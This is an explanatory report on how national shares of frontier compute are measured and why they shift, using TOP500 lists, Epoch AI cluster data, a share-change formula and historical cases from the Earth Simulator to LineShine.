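# How volatile national shares of frontier compute are, and what causes sudden shifts

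## What counts as a country's share of frontier compute

Compute is the processing power that computers supply, and frontier compute is the part of it that can train the most capable AI models of the day. A country's share is the combined speed of its machines divided by the combined speed of all the machines counted. The result depends on which machines one counts, how one measures their speed, and what makes a machine belong to a country, so different figures for the same country need not contradict one another. In June 2026 China had the fastest supercomputer on the best-known list, but only 6% of the machines on it. In the main public survey of AI machines, which runs to early 2025, China had about 15% of the total speed.

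Governments follow national shares of frontier compute because compute drives AI progress and because governing compute may let them govern AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) adds that knowing how AI supercomputers are spread across countries lets a government judge its own competitiveness.

### Operations, speed and precision

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures the amount of arithmetic used for a task, such as training a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. A petaflop/s is 10^15 operations per second and an exaflop/s is 10^18.

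A machine's total computation is its rate multiplied by time. Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the fastest known AI machine in March 2025, with a theoretical speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). The true figure would be lower, because no real training run keeps every chip at full speed. The distinction between rate and total also matters in law, because a compute threshold, the level above which a legal duty applies, can be set as either.

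A chip's speed also depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Numbers with more bits carry more digits but take longer to process. Scientific simulation mostly needs 64 bits, while AI training can use far fewer. Pilz and colleagues describe a move in AI training from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic between 2019 and 2025, and partly on to 8-bit. Describing a machine as "two exaflops" is therefore incomplete without the precision.

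The TOP500 ranks the 500 fastest reported supercomputers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. New editions have come out every June and November since June 1993. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) compiled the June 2026 edition. To enter a machine, its owner runs High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that times the solution of a very large system of linear equations, and submits the result. Taking part is voluntary, so the ranking covers only machines whose owners submitted a result (The Next Platform, *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*).

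The list's compilers rank machines by Rmax, the speed a machine reaches on HPL. They also print Rpeak, the speed it would reach if all its processors did arithmetic at their full rate the whole time. The two measures can give different rankings. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, first appeared on the list in June 2026, in first place with an Rmax of 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80% of its Rpeak. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, came second with 1.809 exaflop/s, 64% of its Rpeak. El Capitan would still be first if the compilers ranked by Rpeak.

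Precision makes a bigger difference. A related benchmark, HPL-MxP, lets a machine do most of its arithmetic in 32-bit, 16-bit or even 8-bit precision, then refines the result to 64-bit accuracy. That brings it closer to AI work, though it still solves a linear-algebra problem rather than training a model. The figures below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) for June and cover the five machines that reach at least one exaflop/s on HPL. Speeds are in exaflop/s, with ranks in brackets.

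| Machine | Country | HPL (Rmax) | Rpeak | HPL-MxP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine | China | 2.198 (1) | 2.736 | 7.92 (4) |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 (2) | 2.821 | 16.7 (1) |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 (3) | 2.056 | 11.4 (3) |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 (4) | 1.980 | 11.6 (2) |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 (5) | 1.226 | 7.92 (5) |

LineShine drops from first by Rmax to fourth by HPL-MxP. Its HPL-MxP score before rounding is 7.9227, against 7.9221 for JUPITER Booster, a machine with less than half its 64-bit speed. If these five machines were all the compute in the world, China's share of the same hardware would be 30% by Rmax, 25% by Rpeak and 14% by HPL-MxP.

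The reason is the processors. Most large machines now pair ordinary processors (CPUs) with accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple operations in parallel and run much faster when the numbers are shorter. According to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Guancha, LineShine is the only one of the five without accelerators, because US export controls kept the Shenzhen centre from getting American ones. LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL, and El Capitan 9.6 times. At the other extreme, CHIE-4, a system of Nvidia B200 chips owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, runs 24.4 times as fast, which moves it from 21st on HPL to seventh on HPL-MxP. The low-precision figure is the better guide for AI, so LineShine's first place is fairly weak evidence of China's ability to train a frontier model.

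### AI chips and clusters

AI developers mostly train on machines that never enter the TOP500, so counting those machines requires different terms. An AI chip is an accelerator suited to AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. To identify AI chips, Pilz and colleagues start from an existing catalogue of machine-learning hardware. For a chip outside the catalogue, they check whether it supports low-precision formats, has dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices (the bulk of the arithmetic in a neural network), has memory with high bandwidth, and has been used to train a notable model.

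An AI cluster is a large set of such chips on one site, networked so that they can train a single model. Pilz and colleagues call it an "AI supercomputer" and require a "contiguous campus". The one-site condition makes sense as long as developers train each model in one place. It may become outdated, because Pilz and colleagues expect companies short of electricity to increasingly spread one training run over several locations.

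Clusters contain different chips, so analysts often measure a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its speed. Colossus had 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the closely related H200, and a total speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or about one petaflop/s per chip. At that rate, a cluster of some other chip with a total of 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s counts as roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents. The rate would be different at 64 or 8 bits, so two H100-equivalent figures are comparable only if they assume the same precision. The conversion also ignores memory and networking, which affect how much of the theoretical speed a training run can use.

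The main public source on clusters is a dataset maintained by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Pilz and colleagues at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI built it from company announcements they found online and from existing compilations, rather than from submissions. They recorded each system's chips, start date, owner and location. They found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and another 225 from before 2019, which they estimate make up 10–20% of the world's capacity of this kind. They calculate a system's speed by adding up the manufacturer's theoretical maximum for each chip at AI precisions, so their figures are closer to Rpeak than to Rmax.

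The dataset includes a cluster if, when it first began operating, it had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI cluster at the time. In March 2025, when Colossus was the fastest, the threshold was about 2,000 H100s. In 2019, when the fastest was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a system equal to 40 H100s would have been enough.

TOP500 entries with many accelerators were among the most important inputs to the Epoch dataset, so when the two sources agree about a government machine, both may be based on the same evidence.

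### One machine, many machines or every chip

Writers use "frontier compute" for quantities of very different size. The narrowest is the single largest machine. It bears most directly on who can train a frontier model, because a training run has usually needed one big cluster. By this measure China leads on the TOP500, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) could report in November that the lead had survived another edition. In Epoch's dataset the leader of March 2025 was Colossus, with a theoretical 200 exaflop/s at 16-bit precision, about 25 times what LineShine scored on HPL-MxP more than a year later. (That comparison sets a theoretical speed against a measured one, so the 25 is rough, but no plausible correction closes the gap.)

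A national share usually means a country's part of the total across all large machines, measured by either number of machines or speed. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives China 30 of the 500 systems and the United States 162. By November, Xinhua's figures were 18 and 163, so China's share of entries fell from 6% to 3.6% in six months. Its share of speed in November was much higher than that, because one Chinese machine, LineShine, supplied 11% of the list's total speed, which ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian trade report, puts at 19.57 exaflop/s. In Epoch's dataset, which leaves out machines without AI chips, the United States had about 75% of total speed in early 2025 and China about 15%.

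Installed compute is the widest measure. It counts every AI chip in use, including the many in smaller data centres that answer users' questions. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate of more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and another that five American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The remaining 29% covers China and everyone else, including other American firms. Single purchases matter much less on this measure, since a new cluster the size of Colossus would be a little over 1% of 15 million H100-equivalents.

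### Where it stands, who owns it, who uses it

A machine can count toward a country's share because it is located there, because a company from there owns it, or because people there use it. Usually all three are true of the same country. LineShine, for example, is in Shenzhen, at the Chinese national centre that runs it.

Maximus-02 is harder to assign to a country. It entered the June 2026 TOP500 at number 18, with 156.1 petaflop/s from Nvidia H200 chips. Its owner is Core42, a cloud and AI company from Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, but the machine is in Buffalo, so Meuer and colleagues list its country as the United States. Counting by location adds 0.8% of the June list's total speed to the American share, while counting by ownership would add it to the Emirates' share instead. That amount is small for the United States, but it could be most of the share of a country with few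 listed machines.

Location is also sometimes uncertain. Eagle, the seventh-fastest machine on the June list, accounts for 3% of the list's total speed and is part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its record has "None" for the town and the United States for the country. The country is probably correct, but readers can't check it against a specific site.

Location and ownership are easy to confuse because their headline figures are similar. In Epoch's dataset, clusters in the United States account for 75% of the combined speed, whoever owns them. The 71% figure is the share of compute that five American companies control anywhere in the world. If one of those companies opened a data centre in Norway, for example, the American share would rise by ownership and fall by location.

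Use is the hardest of these to measure. Pilz and colleagues warn that a cluster's location does not determine who benefits from it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely. The TOP500 records each system's site and country, and Epoch's dataset adds the owner, but neither lists customers, so neither would show a firm in a third country renting time on an Emirati machine in Buffalo.

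## How one machine changes a country's share

A new machine adds to both its country's compute and the total that the country's share is measured against, whichever rule assigns machines to countries. In June 2026, LineShine supplied 2.198 of the TOP500's 18.73 exaflop/s, or 11.7%. How much a machine of that size changes its country's share depends on how much compute the country already had.

### The gain from one purchase

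Let T be the combined speed of all the other machines on the list and C the part of it that belongs to one country, so that the country's share is s = C / T. The country then adds a machine of speed m. Its own speed becomes C + m, the total becomes T + m, and the change in its share is

(C + m) / (T + m) − C / T = m × (T − C) / (T × (T + m)) = (1 − s) × m / (T + m)

The second factor, m / (T + m), is the new machine's share of the enlarged total, which is the same whoever buys it. The first factor, 1 − s, accounts for the new machine diluting the share of every older machine on the list, including the buyer's own. If a country that held half the list buys LineShine, it adds 11.7 points, but its older machines drop from 50% of the total to 44.1%, so its net gain is 5.9 points. A country that held 1% loses almost nothing to dilution, so its net gain is nearly the full 11.7 points.

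The table applies the formula to the June 2026 list, where LineShine is the new machine and T is the combined performance of the other 499, 16.53 exaflop/s.

| Share without LineShine | Share with it | Gain in points | Share multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 12.6% | 11.6 | 12.6 |
| 10% | 20.6% | 10.6 | 2.06 |
| 50% | 55.9% | 5.9 | 1.12 |
| 75% | 77.9% | 2.9 | 1.04 |

When one country adds a machine, each country that adds nothing loses share in proportion to what it already holds. Its loss is s × m / (T + m), where s is its previous share, m is the new machine's compute, and T is the list's total before the addition. A country with 40% of the list would have lost 4.7 percentage points to LineShine alone, with no change in its own compute.

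Smaller machines follow the same rule. HPC7, which the Italian energy company Eni entered at number six in June, runs at 571.5 petaflop/s and added about 2.9 percentage points to Italy's share. The fastest newcomer in November 2026, a South Korean research institute's machine that 翁 reports at 342.6 petaflop/s, added about 1.7 points to South Korea's.

Rearranging the formula shows that a country needs a machine of size m = x × T / (1 − s − x) to gain a share of x. On the November 2026 list, which totals 19.57 exaflop/s, a country holding 1% would need a machine of about 2.2 exaflop/s to gain ten percentage points, almost exactly the size of LineShine. A country holding 40% would need 3.9 exaflop/s, far more than any machine on the list has.

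A faster benchmark run on an existing machine can raise a country's share as much as a small purchase. El Capitan's owner remeasured it at 1.809 exaflop/s for TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), up from 1.742. The extra 67 petaflop/s is about three times what a machine needs to enter the top hundred, and it added roughly a quarter of a percentage point to the share of a country with 40% of the list.

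### Losing share by standing still

The formula compares a list with the same list minus one machine. Between two real lists, other machines change too, which matters a great deal for a country with a large share. The total rose from 14.99 exaflop/s in November 2025 to 18.73 in June 2026, and LineShine was 59% of the increase. A country that held exactly half of the November list and then added only LineShine would have had 9.69 exaflop/s in June, or 51.8% of the total. Its share would have risen by 1.8 points instead of the 5.9 the formula predicts, because other new machines also raised the total. A country that started at 1% would have reached 12.5%, about what the formula predicts.

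If a country's own speed stays constant while the total grows by a factor g each year, its share after t years is

s(t) = s(0) / g^t

so the share halves every ln 2 / ln g years. If the country's own speed grows by a factor c a year, its share is multiplied by c / g each year, and it holds steady only when c equals g. In absolute terms, a country that wants to keep a share s has to supply the fraction s of all the growth. For a country with 40% of the November 2025 list, that meant about 1.5 exaflop/s of additional speed in six months, more than the whole of Frontier.

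Fugaku, at the RIKEN research centre in Kobe, Japan, shows the decay clearly because its speed hasn't changed since November 2020. It entered the TOP500 in first place in June of that year with 416 petaflop/s, and an upgrade took it to 442 by November.

| List | Total (exaflop/s) | Fugaku's rank | Fugaku's part of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2020 | 2.43 | 1 | 18.2% |
| June 2024 | 8.21 | 4 | 5.4% |
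| November 2025 | 14.99 | 7 | 2.9% |
| June 2026 | 18.73 | 9 | 2.4% |
| November 2026 | 19.57 | 9 | 2.3% |

(The June 2024 row comes from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), a blog post that an AI agent researched and wrote. I would not lean on its country totals, but the list total is a figure that TOP500 publishes.)

From November 2020 to June 2026, the list's total performance grew 7.7-fold, or about 44% a year. At that rate, an unchanged machine loses half its share every 1.9 years. To hold 18.2% of the June 2026 list, Fugaku's owners would have needed 3.4 exaflop/s, about 1.5 times LineShine's performance.

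Few countries buy a machine of this class every year, so their shares tend to jump when a machine enters the list and then decline until the next one. With g at 1.44, if a country replaces its largest machine every five years, that machine's share of the total would fall by about 84% between purchases. Two countries with identical budgets and machines, one buying in 2020 and the other in 2025, would look very unequal in any single edition of the list, because national shares partly reflect who bought most recently.

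The decline is also uneven, because new large machines raise the total. Fugaku lost about 0.6 points in the six months to June 2026, when LineShine arrived, but only 0.1 in the next six months. The TOP500 list gained 27 new systems in that second period, the fewest in its history (TOP500, 2026), and the total grew by 4.4%.

AI compute is growing much faster. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the amount added each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year. If the total in use grew at the same rate, a country that bought nothing would lose half its share about every nine months.

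### Three measures of volatility

"Volatile" can mean that a country's share could move a long way, that it has moved a long way, or that it depends on one machine. Each meaning needs its own measure. The following invented example shows how they differ, using three countries over four successive lists, with speeds in petaflop/s and shares in brackets.

| List | Country A | Country B | Country C | Total | Largest machine |
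| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600 (60%) | 50 (5%) | 350 (35%) | 1,000 | 80, in A |
| 2 | 600 (48%) | 300 (24%) | 350 (28%) | 1,250 | 250, in B |
| 3 | 840 (56%) | 300 (20%) | 360 (24%) | 1,500 | 250, in B |
| 4 | 1,160 (58%) | 300 (15%) | 540 (27%) | 2,000 | 250, in B |

Between the first two lists, B buys one 250 petaflop/s machine and nobody else buys anything. After that, B buys nothing, while A and C add many smaller machines. On the fourth list, the largest machine in A has 120 petaflop/s and the largest in C has 100.

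The largest machine's share of the list's total compute measures how much one purchase can change national shares. It equals the factor m / (T + m) from the share formula, which is the most the machine could add to any country's share. In the example, it rises from 8% on the first list to 20% on the second, then falls to 16.7% and 12.5%. On the real list, it was 12.1% in November 2025, when the largest machine was El Capitan, and 11.7% in June 2026, when it was LineShine. The measure barely changed while first place passed from the United States to China. It shows how concentrated the list is, but not which country benefits.

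The average change in share between lists measures how much each country's share actually moved. It is the mean of the changes from one list to the next, ignoring their sign. B's share changed by 19, 4 and 5 points, an average of 9.3. A's changed by 12, 8 and 2, an average of 7.3, and C's by 7, 4 and 3, an average of 4.7.

A looks nearly as volatile as B on this measure for two reasons. Its largest change, the fall of 12 points, came entirely from B's purchase, so a country's share can be volatile even if the country does nothing. Large holders also have more points to lose. Divided by each country's average share, the typical change is 13% for A and 58% for B, which is closer to what most people would mean by volatile. Both versions are worth reporting.

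Recalculating a country's share without its largest machine shows how much the share depends on that machine. The machine is subtracted from both the country's sum and the total. On the fourth list, removing each country's largest machine in turn cuts B's share from 15% to 2.9% (50 / 1,750), but A's only from 58% to 55.3% and C's from 27% to 23.2%. The difference between the two shares is what the country would lose if the machine broke down, was retired or dropped off the list.

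This third measure varies widely between countries on the real list. In November 2026, China's 18 machines had a combined speed of about 2.36 exaflop/s, or 12.0% of the total. Without LineShine, China's share falls to 0.9%. Removing El Capitan lowers the United States' share from 37.8% to 31.5%, and removing Fugaku lowers Japan's from 8.1% to 6.0%. Almost all of China's listed share comes from one machine, which reflects the list's reliance on voluntary submissions more than China's actual computing capacity.

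The three measures can give different results. A country whose only machine is old and slowly falling down the list has a low average change but depends completely on that machine. A country that doubles its compute through hundreds of small purchases may have a high average change and hardly any dependence on one machine. The average change alone can't show whether single purchases dominate national shares, because steady buying and one huge purchase can produce the same number. The share with the largest machine removed distinguishes the two cases.

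### Why rank and share can part ways

News reports about supercomputers mostly give ranks, which are a poor guide to how much national shares have changed. In the invented example, B's share rises by 19 points and then falls by 9, but the countries rank A, C, B on all four lists, so a study that tracked only national ranks would find no volatility.

A machine can also move up the ranking without changing its country's share much, if the machine above it is only slightly faster. In June 2026 Fugaku was ninth with 442.0 petaflop/s and the Swiss machine Alps was tenth with 434.9. If Alps scored 2% higher in a new benchmark run, it would pass Fugaku, but Switzerland's share would rise by less than 0.05 points.

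A rank also doesn't show how large a lead is. LineShine would still have ranked first with 1.82 exaflop/s, just ahead of El Capitan, but its share of the June total would have been 9.9% instead of 11.7%.

LineShine's arrival pushed El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER Booster down one place each in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), though their speeds had not changed. Each machine loses share in proportion to its size, so El Capitan's share of the total fell by 2.4 points and JUPITER Booster's by 1.3. Fugaku fell two places, from seventh in TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) to ninth, but lost only 0.6 points. Then, between June and November, the top ten kept the same order while every machine in it lost about 4% of its share because the total grew.

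A country's rank also depends on the measure used. In November 2026 China had the fastest machine and ranked second by combined speed, but Xinhua reported that it had only the seventh-largest number of systems. One new machine can give a country the top-ranked system overnight, but it adds only one to the country's system count. The effect on rank by combined speed falls between these two and depends on the gaps between countries. LineShine moved China past Japan and Germany, but the United States still had three times China's total.

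## What the TOP500 record since 1993 shows

Single purchases dominate the TOP500 shares of almost every country except the United States. The other main exception is China between 2015 and 2020, when hundreds of mid-sized machines came to matter more to its share than its few very large ones. The American share is less sensitive to any one machine, but three machines with the same owner provide more than half of the country's total speed on the list.

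### Ten large debuts

The table shows ten machines that have entered the list at or near the top since 2002. Speeds are in petaflop/s, and the last column gives each machine's share of the combined speed of all 500 systems.

| Machine | List | Country | Rmax | List total | Part of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | Japan | 0.0359 | 0.222 | 16.2% |
| K computer | June 2011 | Japan | 8.16 | 58.9 | 13.9% |
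| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | China | 33.9 | 223 | 15.2% |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | China | 93.0 | 567 | 16.4% |
| Summit | June 2018 | United States | 122.3 | 1,220 | 10.0% |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | Japan | 415.5 | 2,230 | 18.6% |
| Frontier | June 2022 | United States | 1,102 | 4,400 | 25.0% |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | United States | 1,742 | 11,720 | 14.9% |
| JUPITER Booster | November 2025 | Germany | 1,000 | 14,990 | 6.7% |
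| LineShine | June 2026 | China | 2,198 | 18,730 | 11.7% |

JUPITER Booster had already appeared in June 2025 with 793.4 petaflop/s, according to Climateer Investing's *Top500 Supercomputers List, November 2025* (2025), which reposts a trade report. The row above uses the system's first full measurement.

The list total grew about 84,000-fold between the first row and the last, but the share of it that each machine supplied at its debut shows no clear trend. Five of the ten machines supplied between 13.9% and 16.4% of the total, and only JUPITER Booster, which never ranked first, supplied less than 10%. So a country that starts with almost nothing and buys the world's fastest machine has usually gained 10 to 20 percentage points, and this was as true in 2026 as in 2002. The table omits some machines, such as Sequoia and Titan, which each led the list in 2012, so it shows how big these jumps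 are but not how often they happen.

The Earth Simulator, a Japanese machine for climate modelling, was almost five times as fast as the next machine on the June 2002 list. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *TOP500 Supercomputers for June 2002* (2002) calls this lead unparalleled in the list's history. eWeek reported at the time that the Earth Simulator matched the next 12 systems combined, and that matching it three years earlier would have taken all 500 machines on the list. It kept first place for five lists. Its share of the list's total performance was still smaller than Fugaku's or Frontier's, because the rest of the 2002 list was less concentrated.

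A first-place machine bought today raises its country's share for almost twice as long as one bought around 2000, because the list's total performance now grows more slowly. Feldman (2016), in *China Races Ahead in TOP500 Supercomputer List, Ending US Supremacy*, put that growth at around 90% a year before 2008 and 55% a year afterwards. At those rates, an unchanged machine lost half its share in about 1.1 years in the early period and 1.6 years in the later one. Since late 2020, it has taken about 1.9 years.

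### What the host country had without the machine

The next table shows each country's share with and without its largest machine, for the lists where country totals are available.

| List | Country | Largest machine | Share with it | Share without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2002 | Japan | Earth Simulator | at least 17% | at least 6% |
| June 2015 | China | Tianhe-2 | nearly 14% | about 5% |
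| June 2020 | Japan | Fugaku | 23.8% | 6.3% |
| June 2020 | China | Sunway TaihuLight | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| June 2020 | United States | Summit | 28.9% | 23.8% |
| November 2026 | Japan | Fugaku | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| November 2026 | China | LineShine | 12.0% | 0.9% |
| November 2026 | United States | El Capitan | 37.8% | 31.5% |

The 2002 figures are minimums because they cover only the first 130 systems on the list. The 20 Japanese systems among them add up to 50.5 of the full list's 293 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is a thousandth of a petaflop/s), and the Earth Simulator supplied 71% of that Japanese total (TOP500, 2002). According to the same release, the United States had 51% and Japan was behind Europe, so Japan's true share was between 17% and 24%. Although the Earth Simulator was the most dominant machine in the list's history, Japan ranked behind the United States, and also behind Europe if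 Europe is counted as a bloc.

Japan's share then collapsed to 3% in 2008, according to a report for the US National Science Foundation quoted by Lobner. Japan went through the same cycle with Fugaku, and the later figures are detailed enough to separate that machine from the rest. Between June 2020 and November 2026, Japan's share fell from 23.8% to 8.1%. Fugaku's share fell from 18.6% to 2.3%, which is more than the whole national decline. The share held by all other Japanese machines rose from 5.1% to 5.8%, so Japanese buyers other than RIKEN added computing power slightly faster than the list as a whole.

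China's dependence on its largest machines has varied widely. In 2015 Tianhe-2 supplied about two thirds of China's listed speed. The National Science Board's *China's Progress in Supercomputers* (2018) reports that around 2017 two machines, TaihuLight and Tianhe-2, still supplied more than half. By June 2020 China had 226 systems on the list, and those two machines supplied 27% of its combined speed. Removing TaihuLight would have lowered China's share of the list's total speed by only three percentage points. In November 2026 LineShine supplied 93% of China's listed speed. A country's dependence on one machine can therefore change over time, and a volatility estimate based on China's 2020 systems would have been badly wrong for 2026.

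Slow changes in national shares can also include large single purchases. The report that Lobner quotes describes the American share falling from over 65% in 2008 to 45% in 2015 and attributes most of the loss to growth in Asia, where China rose from 1% to nearly 14% and Japan from 3% to 9%. In June 2015, China's Tianhe-2 alone was 9.3% of the list's total and Japan's K computer another 2.9%, so two purchases account for about 12 of the 19 points the two countries gained.

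### The United States and China, 2016 to 2020

Each country held about a third of the list in these years. A new machine in either country also added to the list's total, which limited how much it could raise that country's share. Their shares still moved by several points at a time.

| List | United States | China | Main event since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2016 | 33.9% | 33.3% | |
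| November 2017 | 29.6% | 35.4% | Top of the list nearly unchanged |
| November 2018 | 38% | 31% | Summit and Sierra enter |
| June 2019 | 38.4% | 29.9% | |
| November 2019 | 37.8% | 31.9% | |
| June 2020 | 28.9% | 25.3% | Fugaku enters |

TaihuLight brought China level with the United States in 2016. Without it, China's share of the November 2016 list would have been a little over 20%, based on the shares in CDRinfo (2016). A surge of smaller systems also contributed. The number of Chinese machines rose from 109 to 167 in the six months to June 2016, partly because internet companies ran the benchmark on their own clusters. Feldman overstated TaihuLight's effect when he wrote that the June list's total "would have barely budged" without it. The total would still have risen 13% in six months, from 420 to 474 petaflop/s, although TaihuLight supplied 63% of the actual increase.

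The US share then fell by more than four points in a year when no new machine displaced the leaders (TOP500, 2017). Two American machines, Summit at Oak Ridge and Sierra at Livermore, reversed the drop in 2018. Their combined speed was about 243 petaflop/s once fully tuned. The US share rose by eight points between November 2017 and November 2018, while the number of American systems fell from 143 to 109. In November 2019 the US share was 37.8% (TOP500, 2019). Removing Summit and Sierra from that list leaves about 27%, slightly less than the US share before they arrived.

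Fugaku's debut in Kobe is the clearest example of dilution in the record, because the United States and China both lost share while adding compute. From November 2019 to June 2020, American listed speed rose about 3%, from 624 to 644 petaflop/s, and Chinese listed speed rose about 7%, from 526 to 565. Over the same period, the American share fell 8.9 points and the Chinese share fell 6.6. By the formula for one purchase, Fugaku alone would have lowered them by 7.6 and 6.4 points. It therefore explains most of the American drop, which was the largest in either country's share in these years.

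Japan had 30 of the 500 systems, but their combined speed was 530 petaflop/s, almost a quarter of the list's total and only 35 petaflop/s less than China's. The New York Times' *Japanese Supercomputer Is Crowned World's Speediest* compared the countries mainly by their numbers of machines, and called Japan a relatively small player in supercomputing.

Between 2016 and 2019, the United States' share changed by an average of 4.3 percentage points from one November to the next and China's by 2.5, or 12% and 8% of their average shares. But the American share barely moved in the year after November 2018, then fell by nearly nine points in the next six months. Large countries' shares stay nearly constant for a few lists and then change suddenly, often because of a machine in another country.

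### Countries that depend on one or two machines in 2026

A few machines determine most countries' shares of the June 2026 list because performance is concentrated at the top. In the data file published by Meuer and colleagues, the top 19 machines account for 11.7 exaflop/s, or 63% of the list's total. The other 481 average 14.5 petaflop/s each, so a country would need about 150 of them to match LineShine. The next table shows the combined performance of the top 19 machines by country.

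| Country | Machines in the first 19 | Combined speed (petaflop/s) | Part of list total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 7 | 5,264 | 28.1% |
| China | 1 | 2,198 | 11.7% |
| Italy | 3 | 1,291 | 6.9% |
| Germany | 1 | 1,000 | 5.3% |
| Japan | 2 | 587 | 3.1% |
| Switzerland | 1 | 435 | 2.3% |
| Finland | 1 | 380 | 2.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 217 | 1.2% |
| Netherlands | 1 | 202 | 1.1% |
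| Spain | 1 | 175 | 0.9% |

Each figure is a minimum for the country's full share. The remaining machines add a lot for Japan and the United States (the full American share in June was about 37.5%) but almost nothing for Finland and Switzerland. In November 2025, LUMI supplied about 97% of Finland's listed speed, and Switzerland had only Alps and two small systems. Without LUMI, Finland's share of the list would drop from about 2% to about 0.1%.

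LUMI also shows why small countries can have such large machines. Ten countries and a European programme paid for it, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, but the TOP500 assigns all of its speed to Finland, where it is located. Finland's share of the list was therefore nearly ten times its share of the world economy. Pooling money makes national shares more volatile because countries that might each have built a small machine build one large machine in a single country instead.

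Germany's share nearly tripled in 17 months, from 3.3% in June 2024 to about 8.9% in November 2025. The increase came from JUPITER Booster, which joined the list in between. Without it, Germany's share would have fallen to about 2.4%. The November shares are estimates. The same blog post gives Germany 1,129 petaflop/s for that month, which cannot be right because JUPITER Booster and the four next-largest German systems it names already add up to 1,139. The estimates assume that the figure dates from June 2025, as it probably does. JUPITER Booster then stood at 793.4 petaflop/s, which would leave about 336 for the other German machines.

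Italy's share depends largely on one company, Eni, which owns HPC7 and HPC6, sixth and eighth on the June 2026 list. Together the two machines reach 1,049 petaflop/s, or 5.6% of the list's total. CINECA, a public research centre, runs Italy's third large machine, Leonardo, which reaches 241 petaflop/s. If Italy's smaller systems have not changed since November 2025, the country's share was about 7.2% in June and would have been 1.7% without Eni's machines.

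Eni has been buying at this level for some time. Its HPC5 entered the list at number six in June 2020 with 35.5 petaflop/s and was then the fastest machine in Europe (TOP500, 2020). It accounted for 1.6% of the list's total performance at the time. Eni kept HPC6 running when it added HPC7, so the new machine raised Italy's total instead of only replacing existing capacity. The company, not an Italian ministry, decides whether to submit its results or buy again, and either decision could move Italy's share by several points.

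Three machines, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, supplied 56% of American speed in November 2026, or 4,174 of the 7,400 petaflop/s that all 163 American systems reached. Without them, the American share of the list's total speed would be 21% instead of 37.8%, still ahead of China's 15%. American speed was much less concentrated in November 2019, when Summit and Sierra supplied 39% of it.

All three belong to the US Department of Energy, which runs them at its national laboratories. Tuolumne, a smaller system at Livermore with the same design as El Capitan, brings the department's part to 59%. The American share could survive the loss of any one machine, but a long gap in the department's purchasing would cut it by almost half.

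### Busy lists and quiet lists

The next table shows how much the list's total speed grew in each of six editions, and the speed of the largest new machine as a share of that increase. The increase is a net figure because new machines push old ones off the bottom of the list.

| List | Growth of total in six months | Largest newcomer | Its speed as part of the increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
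| June 2002 | 65% | Earth Simulator | 41% |
| November 2002 | 32% | Each half of ASCI Q | 11% |
| June 2016 | 35% | Sunway TaihuLight | 63% |
| June 2020 | 35% | Fugaku | 72% |
| June 2026 | 25% | LineShine | 59% |
| November 2026 | 4.4% | HANGANG | 41% |

Total performance grew about as fast in the November 2002 list as it did when TaihuLight or Fugaku arrived, but the release reports "only little changes in geographical distribution". The number of machines above one teraflop/s rose from 23 to 47, and the two largest newcomers were identical halves of one American system, ASCI Q. Growth spread over many buyers raises the total without moving national shares much, because most countries keep up.

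November 2025 was closer to that pattern. The Next Platform (2025) calculated that 21 machines combining Intel processors with Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 chips supplied 47.3% of the 1.48 exaflop/s of new theoretical speed, and that the largest newcomer, a Dell system called Maximus, supplied 17%. Although the top ten kept their places, Germany's share still rose by about 1.4 percentage points that month, because its engineers remeasured JUPITER Booster at 207 petaflop/s above the June result.

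The number of new systems on a list is a poor guide to whether national shares have moved. The June 2020 list had only 51, which TOP500 called the lowest number since 1993, yet Fugaku's arrival on that list cut the US share by almost nine percentage points. insideHPC's *At SC20* (2020) reported that the next list had even fewer new systems. Total performance still rose by 9%, and additional hardware at Fugaku accounted for about an eighth of the increase.

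The November 2026 list had 27 new systems, a record low by what TOP500 called a wide margin. This time national shares also changed little, with the American share going from about 37.5% to 37.8%. Even so, the largest new system, HANGANG at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information, had a performance equal to two fifths of the list's net growth. It ranked 12th, at 342.6 petaflop/s.

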